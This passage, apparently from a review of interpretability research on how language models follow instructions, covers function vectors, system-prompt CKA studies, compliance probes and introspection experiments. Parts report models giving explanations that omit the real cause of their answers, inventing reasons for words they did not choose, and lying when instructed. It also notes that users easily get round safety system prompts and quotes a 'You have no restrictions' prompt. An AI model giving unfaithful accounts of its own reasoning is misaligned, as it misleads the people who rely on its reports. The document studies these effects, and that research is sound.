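To study written instructions, Davidson and colleagues replaced the lists with sentences such as "Map a country to its capital city". A sentence has no answers to shuffle, so they instead used texts that don't reveal the task: Wikipedia passages, instructions for different tasks, and token sequences sampled from the model itself, all about as probable as the real instruction.

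The experiments covered 50 datasets of simple tasks. Given only the question, the models were right less than 20% of the time. Adding the instruction's function vector raised this to over 50% in the best models. Adding vectors built from unrelated heads, or from the heads with the lowest scores, did no better than adding nothing. This control matters because *Who is In Charge?* reports that steering even with random directions made models comply more.

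A short instruction can therefore leave a record compact enough to copy, at least when the task is simple. But Davidson and colleagues built the vectors from prompts on which the model had succeeded, using the five best instructions for each task, and dropped tasks that the model failed too often. Their results therefore describe what happens when a model follows an instruction, but give little evidence about what goes wrong when it doesn't.

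### Instructions and examples leave different records

Models mostly use different attention heads for instructions than for examples. We might expect more overlap if a model inferred the same latent concept from both. Of the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt, only 7 were the same in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and only 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. The top heads for instructions also had lower scores, which suggests that the function is spread across more heads.

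Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, as if each supplied something the other lacked. However, adding the same vector twice worked about equally well in some models, so part of the gain came from adding a stronger signal. Davidson and colleagues also can't rule out a shared representation that their method misses. In the attention heads that both kinds of prompt used, the activations became more alike in later layers.

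Davidson and colleagues also added function vectors from post-trained models to the corresponding base models. In three base models, accuracy rose nearly to the level that the vectors produced in the post-trained versions. In the Llama-3.2 models, the vectors had no effect or slightly lowered accuracy. They also compared four stages of OLMo-2-7B. Vectors from examples worked well at every stage, while vectors from instructions improved after training on example answers and again after training on people's preferences. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference.

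So for simple tasks, some base models can already act on a good internal record of the task, and post-training helps them form that record from a written instruction. This agrees with the earlier finding that steering directions from post-trained models help base models follow instructions.

### Is the record ready before the question arrives?

A function vector comes from the last token of the prompt, after the model has processed both the instruction and the question. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model condenses the instruction before it reaches the question. They tested versions of OLMo-2 with 1 and 7 billion parameters on tasks that included giving the antonym of an adjective and counting the objects in a sentence.

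Researchers recorded the activations at the punctuation mark that ends the instruction. Attention only carries information forward, so the later question could not have influenced them. The researchers then replaced the whole instruction with one filler token, inserted the recorded activations there, and ran the model on the question. The right answer moved up in the model's ranking, so that single position held useful information about the task.

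Inserting the activations of one layer usually helped only a little. Some pairs of layers helped much more than the sum of their separate effects, such as layers 3 and 7 when the task was to say whether an animal can fly. Bigoulaeva and colleagues scored each answer by one divided by its rank, which exaggerates this pattern somewhat, because a move from second place to first adds 0.5 and a move from tenth to fifth adds only 0.1. But they found the same pattern in the larger models' raw scores. If layers work in combination like this, methods that test one component at a time, including step 3 above, will underestimate components whose effect depends on other components.

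Bigoulaeva and colleagues then traced which attention heads connected the end of the instruction to the answer in the 1-billion-parameter models. The early layers used nearly the same heads for every instruction, while the later layers used different heads for different tasks. They conclude that the record works as a "circuit selector" that determines which later parts of the model process the question. To limit computation, they followed only the tokens each head attended to most, so they may have missed other routes.

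A probe could identify the task from these records with more than 98% accuracy, even in base models. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that base models form the same records, and that post-training enables the records to select circuits. This is hard to reconcile with Davidson and colleagues' result, where some base models needed only a better vector. The results may differ because the two studies looked at different positions. The record in *Patches of Nonlinearity* is at the end of the instruction and still has to influence the position where the answer begins, whereas a function vector summarises activity at that later position. Base models might not reliably carry the information from the first position to the second, but neither study tests this.

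One of their instructions had two sentences: "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." For this instruction, the most influential routes started from the first full stop, not the last. The model seems to have condensed the first sentence as soon as it was complete. If it does this generally, it would form five partial records of the lighthouse instruction, one at the end of each sentence, and would still have to combine them.

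### Records that last for one step

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, give a reason to doubt that one record can govern a long answer. The Google DeepMind researchers used examples to convey tasks to Gemma 3 base models. They then copied the activations at one token, in one layer, into a prompt without examples and checked whether the model could do the task.

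Once the model had seen a full example, a probe could identify which of 14 tasks it was doing from almost any of the formatting tokens in the prompt. But copying the activations usually restored the task only if they came from the colon immediately before the answer. Information about the task was therefore present throughout, but the model had it in a usable form only just before the answer. Li and colleagues use the term "inert" for the form that persists across the other tokens.

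When a task required a different operation on each of several words, the copied activations supported only the first operation. Activations that supported the later operations appeared at the commas just before those answers, but copying only the activations at the commas didn't restore the full ability. On two counting tasks, the copied activations recovered less than half of the models' normal accuracy, even after 32 examples.

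These results seem to conflict with those of Bigoulaeva and colleagues, who found a usable record well before the answer. The difference in methods could explain this, because Li and colleagues copied one layer at a time, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that single layers had little effect. The tasks also differed, since a list of examples has no final sentence that states what to do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may be spread over several tokens or layers, which their method can't restore together.

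In the lighthouse keeper example, a lasting record would let the model keep all five demands available throughout the answer. If records form only when they are needed, the model has to retrieve "never write 'because'" each time the word becomes likely, and it could fail each time.

### From reading the instruction to acting on it

The patching experiments with "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange" examine the same question layer by layer. Swapping the key word's activations stopped changing the answer beyond a certain layer, which Pola and Balasubramanian call the onset. They interpret it as the point where the model shifts from reading the instruction to carrying it out.

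Two further results support this. Swapping the activations at the last token before the answer had almost no effect before the onset and some effect after it, so the information seems to have moved to that token in between. The onset also stayed at about the same depth when the task had two steps, such as looking up either a colour or an animal and then giving the first letter of the word found. Swapping unrelated words in the prompt never changed the answer.

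In most of these tasks, the two prompts differed only in which item the model had to look up, not in the rule, so the onset shows only when later layers stop depending on the activations at one word. The letter task is closer to a real change of instruction, because "first" and "last" require different operations there. The fitting procedure also fits the best single break in the curve, so it would produce an onset even if the decline were gradual. This is less of a concern for the one-step tasks, where the drop was sharp.

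More importantly, every answer was a single word. The model runs through its layers for every token it writes and can attend to the instruction each time. An onset at layer 12 for the first word, for example, doesn't show whether the model still uses the instruction for the two-hundredth. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) introduces a measure that would help here, the share of attention that goes to the constraints while the model generates its answer.

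Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, show how an instruction can change a model's internal representations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B true and false statements and told it either to be honest or to lie. For each condition, they computed a "factuality direction", the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. In the earlier layers, the directions for the two conditions were nearly parallel. In subsequent layers, the lying direction turned until it was perpendicular to the honest one, and by the late layers the two were almost opposite.

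The model seems to first work out whether the statement is true and then reverse the result. The pattern held across many different wordings of the instruction to lie. A similar rotation occurred when the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint, so the rotation isn't specific to lying. When the model got facts wrong without being told to, true and false statements were less clearly separated to begin with.

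Yang and colleagues also copied the average outputs of attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. A few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the change in the answers and also produced the rotation. Randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The researchers note that this doesn't prove the rotation causes the lie, because the same heads might cause both. They also left out the trials in which the model failed to follow the instruction, so it is unclear whether the rotation stops halfway when the model fails to lie.

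The instruction to "describe the past instead" when someone asks about the future might work similarly, with the model first representing tomorrow's weather and then replacing it. This is a guess, since yesterday's weather isn't simply the opposite of tomorrow's.

### How many layers does a system prompt alter?

Usama and Chang studied how much of a model's processing system prompts change. They gave 17 post-trained models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 100 general questions with each of 20 system prompts and with no system prompt. They then compared the activations at each layer.

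Their similarity measure is called centred kernel alignment (CKA). For one question and one layer, let $X$ be a table with one row of activations for each token when there is no system prompt, and let $Y$ be the same table when there is one. After subtracting the average row from each table,

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|^2}{\|X^\top X\|\,\|Y^\top Y\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. You can picture each table as a cloud of points, one for each token. CKA compares the shapes of the two clouds. It equals 1 if the shapes match, even if one cloud is a rotated or evenly enlarged copy of the other, and it falls towards 0 as they become unrelated.

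Usama and Chang average this over the 100 questions and count a layer as altered if the result is below 0.95. They call the share of altered layers the penetration depth. These are the averages for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters:

| Category | Example of a prompt | Penetration depth |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a Shakespearean actor. Respond in iambic pentameter." | 50.3% |
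| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

Persona prompts also altered more layers than safety prompts in large models. The shares were 81.5% and 9.1% in Llama-3.1-70B, and 33.0% and 5.1% in Qwen-2.5-72B. Model size made less difference than model family. Averaged over all the prompts, the share of layers altered in Qwen rose only from about 19% at 14 billion parameters to about 20% at 72 billion, while in Llama-3.1-70B it was 64%.

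Usama and Chang also trained a probe at each layer to identify a prompt's category from how the prompt changed the activations. In the 14 smaller models, the probes were right 97.8% of the time on average and at least 85% of the time at every layer, compared with 21% by chance. They conclude that models encode every system prompt but restructure their processing for only some. A safety prompt, they write, is "seen" but not deeply "acted upon". They think this is why users can so easily get round safety instructions in system prompts.

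Encoding an instruction is different from acting on it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a clear example. Researchers told Claude models to think about a particular word, and they could detect the word in the activations of every model. In Claude Opus 4.1, the word's signal had faded to its normal level by the final layer, so it had practically no effect on what the model wrote. It is much less clear that safety prompts are another example.

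### Did the safety prompts have anything to do?

A prompt such as "never provide harmful information" matters only when someone asks for harmful information. Usama and Chang say their questions cover factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and instruction following, and they mention no harmful requests. A model that obeyed a safety prompt perfectly would answer nearly all such questions as it would without the prompt. A demand for iambic pentameter applies to every answer, so the gap between 7% and 50% may only reflect how often each kind of prompt was relevant. To show that models don't act on safety prompts, the researchers would have needed questions to which those prompts apply.

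CKA also can't detect a change that is the same for every token. Suppose that a system prompt adds the same vector $b$ to the activations of every token in the question. Every row of the table changes by $b$, and so does the average row. Subtracting the average therefore removes $b$, and CKA stays at exactly 1. Researchers make this sort of change when they steer a model, and Usama and Chang cite evidence that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request. A safety prompt could therefore strongly affect behaviour without changing CKA. The probe would easily detect the shift because it used the change in activations itself.

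In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same stories or pictures under two prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They looked for a rule that would turn the activations under one prompt into those under the other, starting with the simplest. A shift that was identical for every input explained more of the change than any refinement they added to it. Applying this shift at a single layer moved the answers substantially towards the other prompt's task. Because the shift doesn't change the distances between the inputs' activations, a measure based on those distances would have missed it.

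More complex rules, which also stretched and mixed the dimensions, came closer to the other prompt's behaviour, so the shape matters too. Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured a shift across many stories at the last token, whereas CKA, as Usama and Chang used it, ignores a shift across the tokens of one question. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's result shows that a plain shift can change behaviour, but not how large a shift the safety prompts caused.

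The cut-off exaggerates the contrast between categories. Usama and Chang prove that for small changes, the drop in CKA grows with the square of the change. Suppose a persona prompt lowers CKA to 0.92, a drop of 0.08. A change half as large would lower it by only about 0.02, to 0.98, and the layer would count as unaltered. They defend the cut-off of 0.95 by comparing activations under identical prompts, which gave an average CKA of 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. They say the cut-off is about 300 standard deviations below that average, but by their own figures it is about 16. That is still far beyond chance variation, so a layer can differ reliably from the baseline without counting as altered.

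Usama and Chang also found that the prompt "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely" produced almost the same profile across the layers as the restrictive safety prompts, with an average correlation of 0.997. They conclude that the two engage identical pathways. The correlation doesn't establish this, because two prompts could shift the activations in opposite directions at the same layers and still have identical profiles. The similarity may also have nothing to do with safety. Neither kind of prompt changed CKA much or gave the model much reason to answer these questions differently, and any short prompt might produce small dips at the same layers. Usama and Chang don't report the correlation with minimal prompts, which would test this.

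### What the probe and the patching test add

The probe's 97.8% result is weaker evidence than it seems. Usama and Chang trained and tested the probe on the same 19 prompts, combined with 100 questions, and don't say that they held out whole prompts. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise each prompt individually, even if safety prompts and format prompts don't differ in any general way. The result still shows that the activations carry information about which prompt was used, but that is unsurprising.

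Researchers tested whether the altered layers matter by running the models with each system prompt and replacing the activations in the five most altered layers with those from a run without a system prompt. They then did the same with the five least altered layers and compared how much each replacement changed the share of output lines that looked like computer code. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing the most altered layers changed this share more. In the three largest models, it changed the share by over 0.42, compared with under 0.03 for the least altered layers.

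This confirms that the changes in those layers affect the output, but it may not show much more. If the system prompt also changed the activations least in the layers with the highest CKA, replacing those activations would have little effect, whatever the layers' role. A high CKA doesn't guarantee that the change was small, because CKA ignores a uniform shift. A fairer test would compare layers whose activations changed by the same amount. The test also used only ten questions, all of them requests for Python code, such as a function that reverses a string. Those questions suit prompts like "Only write code, no explanations", but they can't show whether any layer carries out a safety instruction.

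A more useful check by Usama and Chang measured how much the wording of each model's answers varied across the 20 prompts. Models with greater penetration depth gave more varied answers, with a rank correlation of 0.761 across the 17 models. Penetration depth is therefore related to behaviour, but this comparison between models doesn't show that a prompt with low penetration depth has little effect within one model.

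On ordinary questions, persona and format prompts change the relations between tokens through much of the model, and safety prompts change them much less. The persona result may partly reflect other instructions, because three of the four persona prompts also included a request about the answer, such as verse or simple explanations. Prompts that only named a profession were counted as domain prompts, and they altered about half as many layers. Still, "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology" includes no such request and altered 48% of layers, so character seems to matter by itself.

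### Is there a single signal for compliance?

Earlier researchers reported an "instruction-following dimension", a single internal signal for whether a model is following its instructions. If models have such a signal, a long prompt might strengthen or weaken it as a whole. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, looked for it in three small models by training probes to distinguish answers that met a demand from answers that didn't. They tested nine kinds of demand, from word counts and JSON formatting to sentiment and formality.

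The probes showed little sign of a signal common to all nine demands. A general probe trained on all of them did worse than most of the specialised ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, its average accuracy was 72%, compared with 82% for the probe that specialised in character counts. Probes trained on one demand often failed on another, and deleting the information that one probe relied on did little to reduce the accuracy of most others. Probes for structural demands worked within the first layers, while those for topic or tone did best in later ones.

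Rocchetti and Ferrara also conclude that models monitor compliance while they write rather than planning it beforehand, because their probes performed at chance until the answer began. Their method guarantees chance performance before that point. They collected answers in advance, from several models and existing texts, and ran each one through the model after its prompt, instead of probing the model as it composed an answer. The same prompt could precede a good answer or a bad one, so the activations before the answer couldn't indicate which was coming. Once the answer had begun, a probe might simply detect a forbidden word in the text.

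When models write their own answers, their activations before the first word can be informative, as probes showed in the earlier experiment with contradictory instructions.

The evidence against a single signal is better, though it comes from probes, which show what the activations contain more than what the model uses. If there is no single signal, the model playing the lighthouse keeper has no general level of obedience that rises or falls. It could keep opening with the wind while it stops following the instruction about the ship's bells.

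### Five demands in one prompt

These studies allow some guesses about the lighthouse instruction. "You are the keeper of a lighthouse logbook" resembles the domain prompts, so on its own it might alter a moderate share of layers. The demands about wind and bells concern form and should increase that share. The rule about the future is conditional, like a safety prompt, so it should change little when the user asks about the history of Lisbon. A researcher who tested it only with such questions might wrongly conclude that it has no effect.

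The fading records that Li and colleagues found could explain why compliance in earlier experiments fell most for instructions about the end of the answer, and why repeating the instruction late in the prompt helped. But fading alone would also predict lower compliance with prohibitions, since a ban on a word has to hold until the last sentence, and those experiments found hardly any drop. Perhaps the model doesn't need an active record of a ban as long as the forbidden word is unlikely anyway.

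The largest gap is in explaining how a model combines several demands. The persona and safety prompts that Usama and Chang used averaged about 14 and 15 tokens. The lighthouse instruction is more than twice as long, and the prompts of working agents are often far longer. Usama and Chang found no clear link between length and penetration depth, but they compared only prompts of one or two sentences. Their measurements also stop before the model writes its answer. Rocchetti and Ferrara leave prompts with several demands to future work. Pola and Balasubramanian also leave to future work the question of whether a model processes the parts of an instruction one by one or in parallel.

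If each demand adds its own direction to the activations, the angles between those directions affect the strength of each demand. When two directions have equal length and cosine similarity $c$, adding the second multiplies the component along the first by $1 + c$. If they are perpendicular, $c$ is 0 and neither affects the other. If $c$ is −0.3, each demand loses 30% of its strength, and several such demands could weaken one another until the model drops one. This picture may be wrong if layers combine in the non-additive way that Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe. To find out, researchers would have to measure the demands of a long prompt separately and together, from the first token of the answer to the last.

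## Can intuition, the model's own account or interpretability tools be trusted?

Most people who write system prompts can't measure activations, so when a prompt works, they explain it by intuition or ask the model why it answered as it did. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also use probes, patching and steering, but these tools sometimes give convincing results that are wrong.

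### Explaining a result after it happens

Suppose a team deletes "You are the keeper of a lighthouse logbook" from a prompt, and the model then gives numbers in ship's bells more often. The team might say the character had been distracting the model from the rules. If the model had used bells less often, the team could have said the character had made them seem natural. Either explanation would convince someone who had just learned the result.

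An explanation that fits both an increase and a decrease gains little support from either. Suppose each result has a probability of 50% under that explanation, while an increase has a probability of 90% under a rival. By Bayes' rule, an increase multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, whereas a decrease divides them by 0.5/0.1, or 5. People who explain a result only after seeing it never risk a wrong prediction, and they tend to prefer a good story. For the archivist prompt that raised maths scores, for example, a theory about its solemn mood is more appealing than one about a limit on answer length.

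One way to test intuition is to have experienced prompt writers predict which of two prompts will work better, then run both to check. No published study seems to have done this. The closest is *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), which tested whether various prompts made models better at predicting events. In the main analysis, which the researchers had fixed in advance, no prompt helped, and one written by a superforecaster (a person with an exceptional record of predicting events) made the forecasts less accurate. A simpler secondary analysis found that some prompts helped, including one that combined step-by-step reasoning with advice to take a deep breath. The superforecaster presumably expected the prompt to help, but nobody recorded a prediction, and skill at forecasting events may not extend to forecasting what models do.

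*Why is prompting hard?* (2025) used sequence predictors so simple that researchers could work out the best prompt exactly. In a task that rewarded a balance between trying new options and sticking with good ones, the intuitive choice was to show the predictor examples of expert play. These prompts did worse than one that showed no exploration at all. Even with 100,000 simulated runs to estimate the value of each prompt, trial and error picked the best one only about 80% of the time.

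Researchers' informal expectations have sometimes been wrong too. Hewitt expected a model trained on answers without questions to produce nonsense, and Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to choose its rhymes at the last moment. We can't infer from these cases how often researchers are wrong, because people are more likely to mention an expectation when the result surprised them.

### Asking the model why

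If the keeper stops using ship's bells, a user can ask the model why. It will usually give a sensible answer, but it produces that answer the same way as any other text, and its training text includes many examples of people explaining themselves. People's explanations aren't always reliable either. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often make up plausible causes for their own behaviour.

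Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's explanation of its answer can omit the real cause. They gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning supported the choice with arguments about the question and almost never mentioned the pattern.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 with the computation behind its answer. The model added the numbers correctly and, when asked how, described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. But when the researchers traced the model's features, they found two processes running in parallel. One estimated the total, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ended in 5. Combining these results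 gave 95.

The mismatch makes sense, because the model can learn to add and to explain addition from different parts of its training text. Ordinary next-token training rewards any method that predicts the right digit, and it rewards reproducing a textbook's explanation whether or not the model adds that way. The same applies to an unusual instruction, except that no textbook explains why a model forgot about ship's bells, so the model has to improvise an explanation.

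In another experiment, a model invented a reason for a word it had not chosen. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in the reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. Lindsey then added a direction for "bread" to the model's activations at the original sentence, before the reply. With this change, the model called the word an accident less often and made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

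The experiment also gives some evidence in favour of self-reports. Adding the direction after the reply did not have this effect, and neither did adding a direction for another word, so the model's judgement about what it had intended depended partly on its earlier activations. But the reason it gave was false, since the word had come from Lindsey. The result also may not extend to images. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) showed a vision-language model a picture, filled in its answer about the main object, and asked whether it had intended that answer. The model's responses fitted a simpler rule of accepting the answer if it matched the picture.

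### Can a model detect a change to its activations?

It is hard to check what a model reports about itself when nobody knows the truth. Lindsey got round this by creating an internal state and then asking about it:

1. Record the activations just before the model answers "Tell me about dust", and subtract the average for other words. The result is a direction for "dust".
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
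3. Add the direction while the model processes the question and answers it.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before it mentions dust, and then identifies dust correctly.

The order matters in step 4 because a model pushed strongly towards "dust" will eventually write about dust, and could then infer from its own text that something had happened.

Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. The public Claude models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, and injecting the same directions didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions. In one of many clear failures, the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean" and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested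 that it had noticed.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. They scored detection separately from naming the right concept, and averaged over several strengths. These are the highest rates at any layer, among coherent answers:

| Model | Detected an injection | Named it correctly | False alarms |
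|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |

"Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect them to guess something related, such as "sand" for "dust". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is odd without identifying it, and that they then guess.

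Even the evidence for detection is doubtful in places. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection when asked about another model as when asked about itself. At one of the settings where its reports about itself looked most genuine, it also claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its detection rate at that setting, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain its detections. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, a general shift in the outputs could fully account for success on yes-or-no questions. But the model could also tell which of ten sentences the researchers had altered far more often than chance, if they made the change in an early layer.

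The prompt also strongly affects what a model reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reported 0.3% of injections by default. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, while false alarms rose by 0.6%. Even without the document, the activations contained signs of detection, but these faded in the last few layers. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection is strongest when the model is in its post-trained assistant role, so post-training seems to bring out much of the ability.

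### When the cause is an instruction

These experiments test whether a model notices an artificial change to its activations. Someone who asks a model about an instruction wants to know whether it can recognise the effect of text in its prompt. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) came close to testing this in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They left the activations unchanged and, before asking about injected thoughts, told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

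Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought anyway. This might have been the best answer available, because the only other option was that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, that somebody had manipulated the prompt. With this option included, Llama's accuracy was close to chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Neither model could reliably identify the cause, although it was written in plain English just above the question.

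Singh and colleagues think that models could probably learn to make this distinction with training. They claim that success on the original test doesn't show that a model monitors its own activations, because it might just be responding to anything unusual. They compare this to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are large enough. Such a program could be very accurate without representing anything about its own state.

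Singh and colleagues also reconsidered an experiment in which models predicted how they would respond when a false statement in the prompt contradicted what they had learned in training. Gemma-3-27B's predictions of how strongly it would favour the true answer were 48% accurate, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three categories. A simple classifier reached 57% using only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and nothing from the model's later layers. The model could therefore have based its predictions on familiar facts about the names, without introspection.

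Some evidence is more favorable to self-reports. Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models could then report those weights accurately, although nothing in the question revealed them. But training had stored the weights in the models' parameters. An instruction that a model receives for the first time affects only its activations, so this result may not apply to such instructions.

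### Thinking about aquariums while writing something else

A model's output can also fail to show what an instruction did. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Claude models were told to think about a particular word, such as "aquariums", while copying an unrelated sentence. The direction for "aquariums" was stronger in the activations when the models were told to think about aquariums than when they were told not to. It was often stronger than normal even when they were told not to. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct order.

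*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, shows more of what happens in between. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates, for each token in the vocabulary, the direction in the model's activations that makes it more likely to produce that token now or later, averaged over 1,000 ordinary prompts. Researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "orange" as the top token in several layers. When they told it to work out $3^2 - 2$ instead, "nine" appeared first and "seven" in later layers. In the last few layers, the readout switched to the next piece of the copied sentence.

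The model may represent the word just because it is in the prompt. The paper reports that a bare mention could activate a concept almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. The difference between "think about" and "don't think about" is better evidence, since both instructions mention the word. When Lindsey replaced the instructions with statements such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", the difference mostly shrank or disappeared.

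The effect also appears in other kinds of model. *Did I See It or Think It?* found that telling a model to imagine an object produced a stronger representation of it than telling the model not to think about it. This was true for 95–99% of objects in the later layers. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) studied models that can also generate images, and turned their activations at single tokens into pictures. When one model copied neutral sentences while thinking of an object, 97 of the 105 successful readings came from the word "the". In another model, 12 of 13 came from the final full stop. A researcher who looked only at other tokens could have wrongly concluded that the instruction had no effect.

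Nobody seems to know how this works. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, accepts much of the paper's evidence but, by its own account, offers no good hypothesis for why "think about X" has this effect.

### What interpretability tools can do

In these cases the copied sentence is the same whether or not the model is "thinking" about oranges, so testing the output would not reveal the difference. Researchers can detect it with interpretability tools, which also let them change a proposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes.

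For example, when researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. They removed the part of the activations along the "Soccer" direction, added an equal amount along "Rugby", and left the rest unchanged. The model then reported that it had thought of rugby. This is stronger evidence than an explanation after the fact, because the swap could easily have failed to change the answer.

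Interpretability tools can also distinguish between mechanisms that give the same output. The answer 95 doesn't reveal whether the model carried the 1, but the features that Lindsey and colleagues traced suggest that it didn't. In small networks trained on clock arithmetic, where numbers start again after reaching a limit, researchers have found at least two methods, which they call the "clock" and the "pizza". Such tools might show whether a model told to avoid "because" suppresses the word each time it becomes likely or plans sentences that don't need it.

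### How the tools mislead

Because a probe draws on thousands of activations, it can find patterns that the language model never uses. To check for this, researchers can train a second probe on meaningless labels, such as a random category for each word. If the second probe is nearly as accurate, the first result is weak evidence about the language model. Researchers can also delete the information the first probe found from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, covers both checks.

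The global workspace paper shows that most of a representation can have little effect on a given behaviour. The researchers split the direction for each concept into a part built from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, yet swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. A probe could presumably have read the concept from the remainder too, and a researcher might then have tried to control the model's answers with a direction that hardly affects them.

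Patching can mislead in a subtler way, which Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described in 2023. Suppose that we look at just two activations, $(a, b)$. They are $(1, 0)$ when the prompt contains the lighthouse instruction and $(-1, 0)$ when it doesn't. Later layers ignore $a$ and respond only to $b$, which is 0 in both cases, so these two activations can't be how the instruction works. Now a researcher patches only the part along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, copying it from the run with the instruction into the run without:

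$$(-1, 0) + \big[(1, 0)\cdot v - (-1, 0)\cdot v\big]\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The patch has raised $b$ to 1, a value it never takes in either run. Later layers respond to this value and the output changes, so the researcher wrongly concludes that $v$ carries the instruction. Copying both activations in full would have given $(1, 0)$ and changed nothing, so comparing the two patches exposes the error.

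Some methods even give convincing results on networks that have learned nothing. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that an image classifier supposedly relied on. Some methods produced much the same maps after the researchers replaced the classifier's trained parameters with random ones. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues found that features from sparse autoencoders got similar automated interpretability scores whether the language model was trained or random. A clear label on a feature is therefore not enough to show that the model has learned the concept. Steering with the feature, as in the work on the "toxic persona", provides better evidence.

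### Steering in random directions

Steering needs a control as well, because a large enough push in any direction will change something. In *Who is In Charge?*, Siqi Zeng studied conflicts between system and user messages in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes predicted which instruction the model would follow, scoring at least 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zeng then looked for a direction that would make the model obey the system message.

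The model tends to side with an expert majority over a minority, so Zeng computed a direction by taking the average activations for those conflicts and subtracting the average for conflicts between system and user. In one test, the system message asked for fewer than 5 words, the user asked for at least 30, and the question was the capital of China. Adding the direction shortened the answer. It also shortened the answer when Zeng swapped the two demands so that the system message asked for the longer one. Zeng concludes that the direction strengthens instruction following in general, whoever gives the instruction. According to the conference abstract for *Who is In Charge?*, random directions also boosted compliance.

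When two demands contradict each other, a shorter answer complies better with one and worse with the other, so shorter answers alone can't show that compliance has increased overall. At the two highest strengths in the published examples, the model seems to have been breaking down rather than complying better. The first prompt produced "I'm excited and happy to provide a detailed answer!" and "I is a fascinating city known at the West." Both have nine words, which satisfies neither demand.

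The evidence about random directions is even more limited. A random direction of the same length shortened the answers at some strengths but slightly lengthened them at others. It had no effect when the demands were swapped, and the answer stayed at about one word. Zeng presents these results as case studies, and they come from one model.

Steering with random directions is still a valuable control. The activations that Zeng steered have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64, with the chosen one. If random directions work nearly as well, the effect probably comes from disturbing the model in general. Other experiments have passed this test more clearly. Davidson and colleagues found that vectors from unrelated attention heads worked no better than adding nothing. In Lindsey's experiment, random directions made Opus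 4.1 report an injected thought in only 9 of 100 trials, even though they were much stronger than the concept directions.

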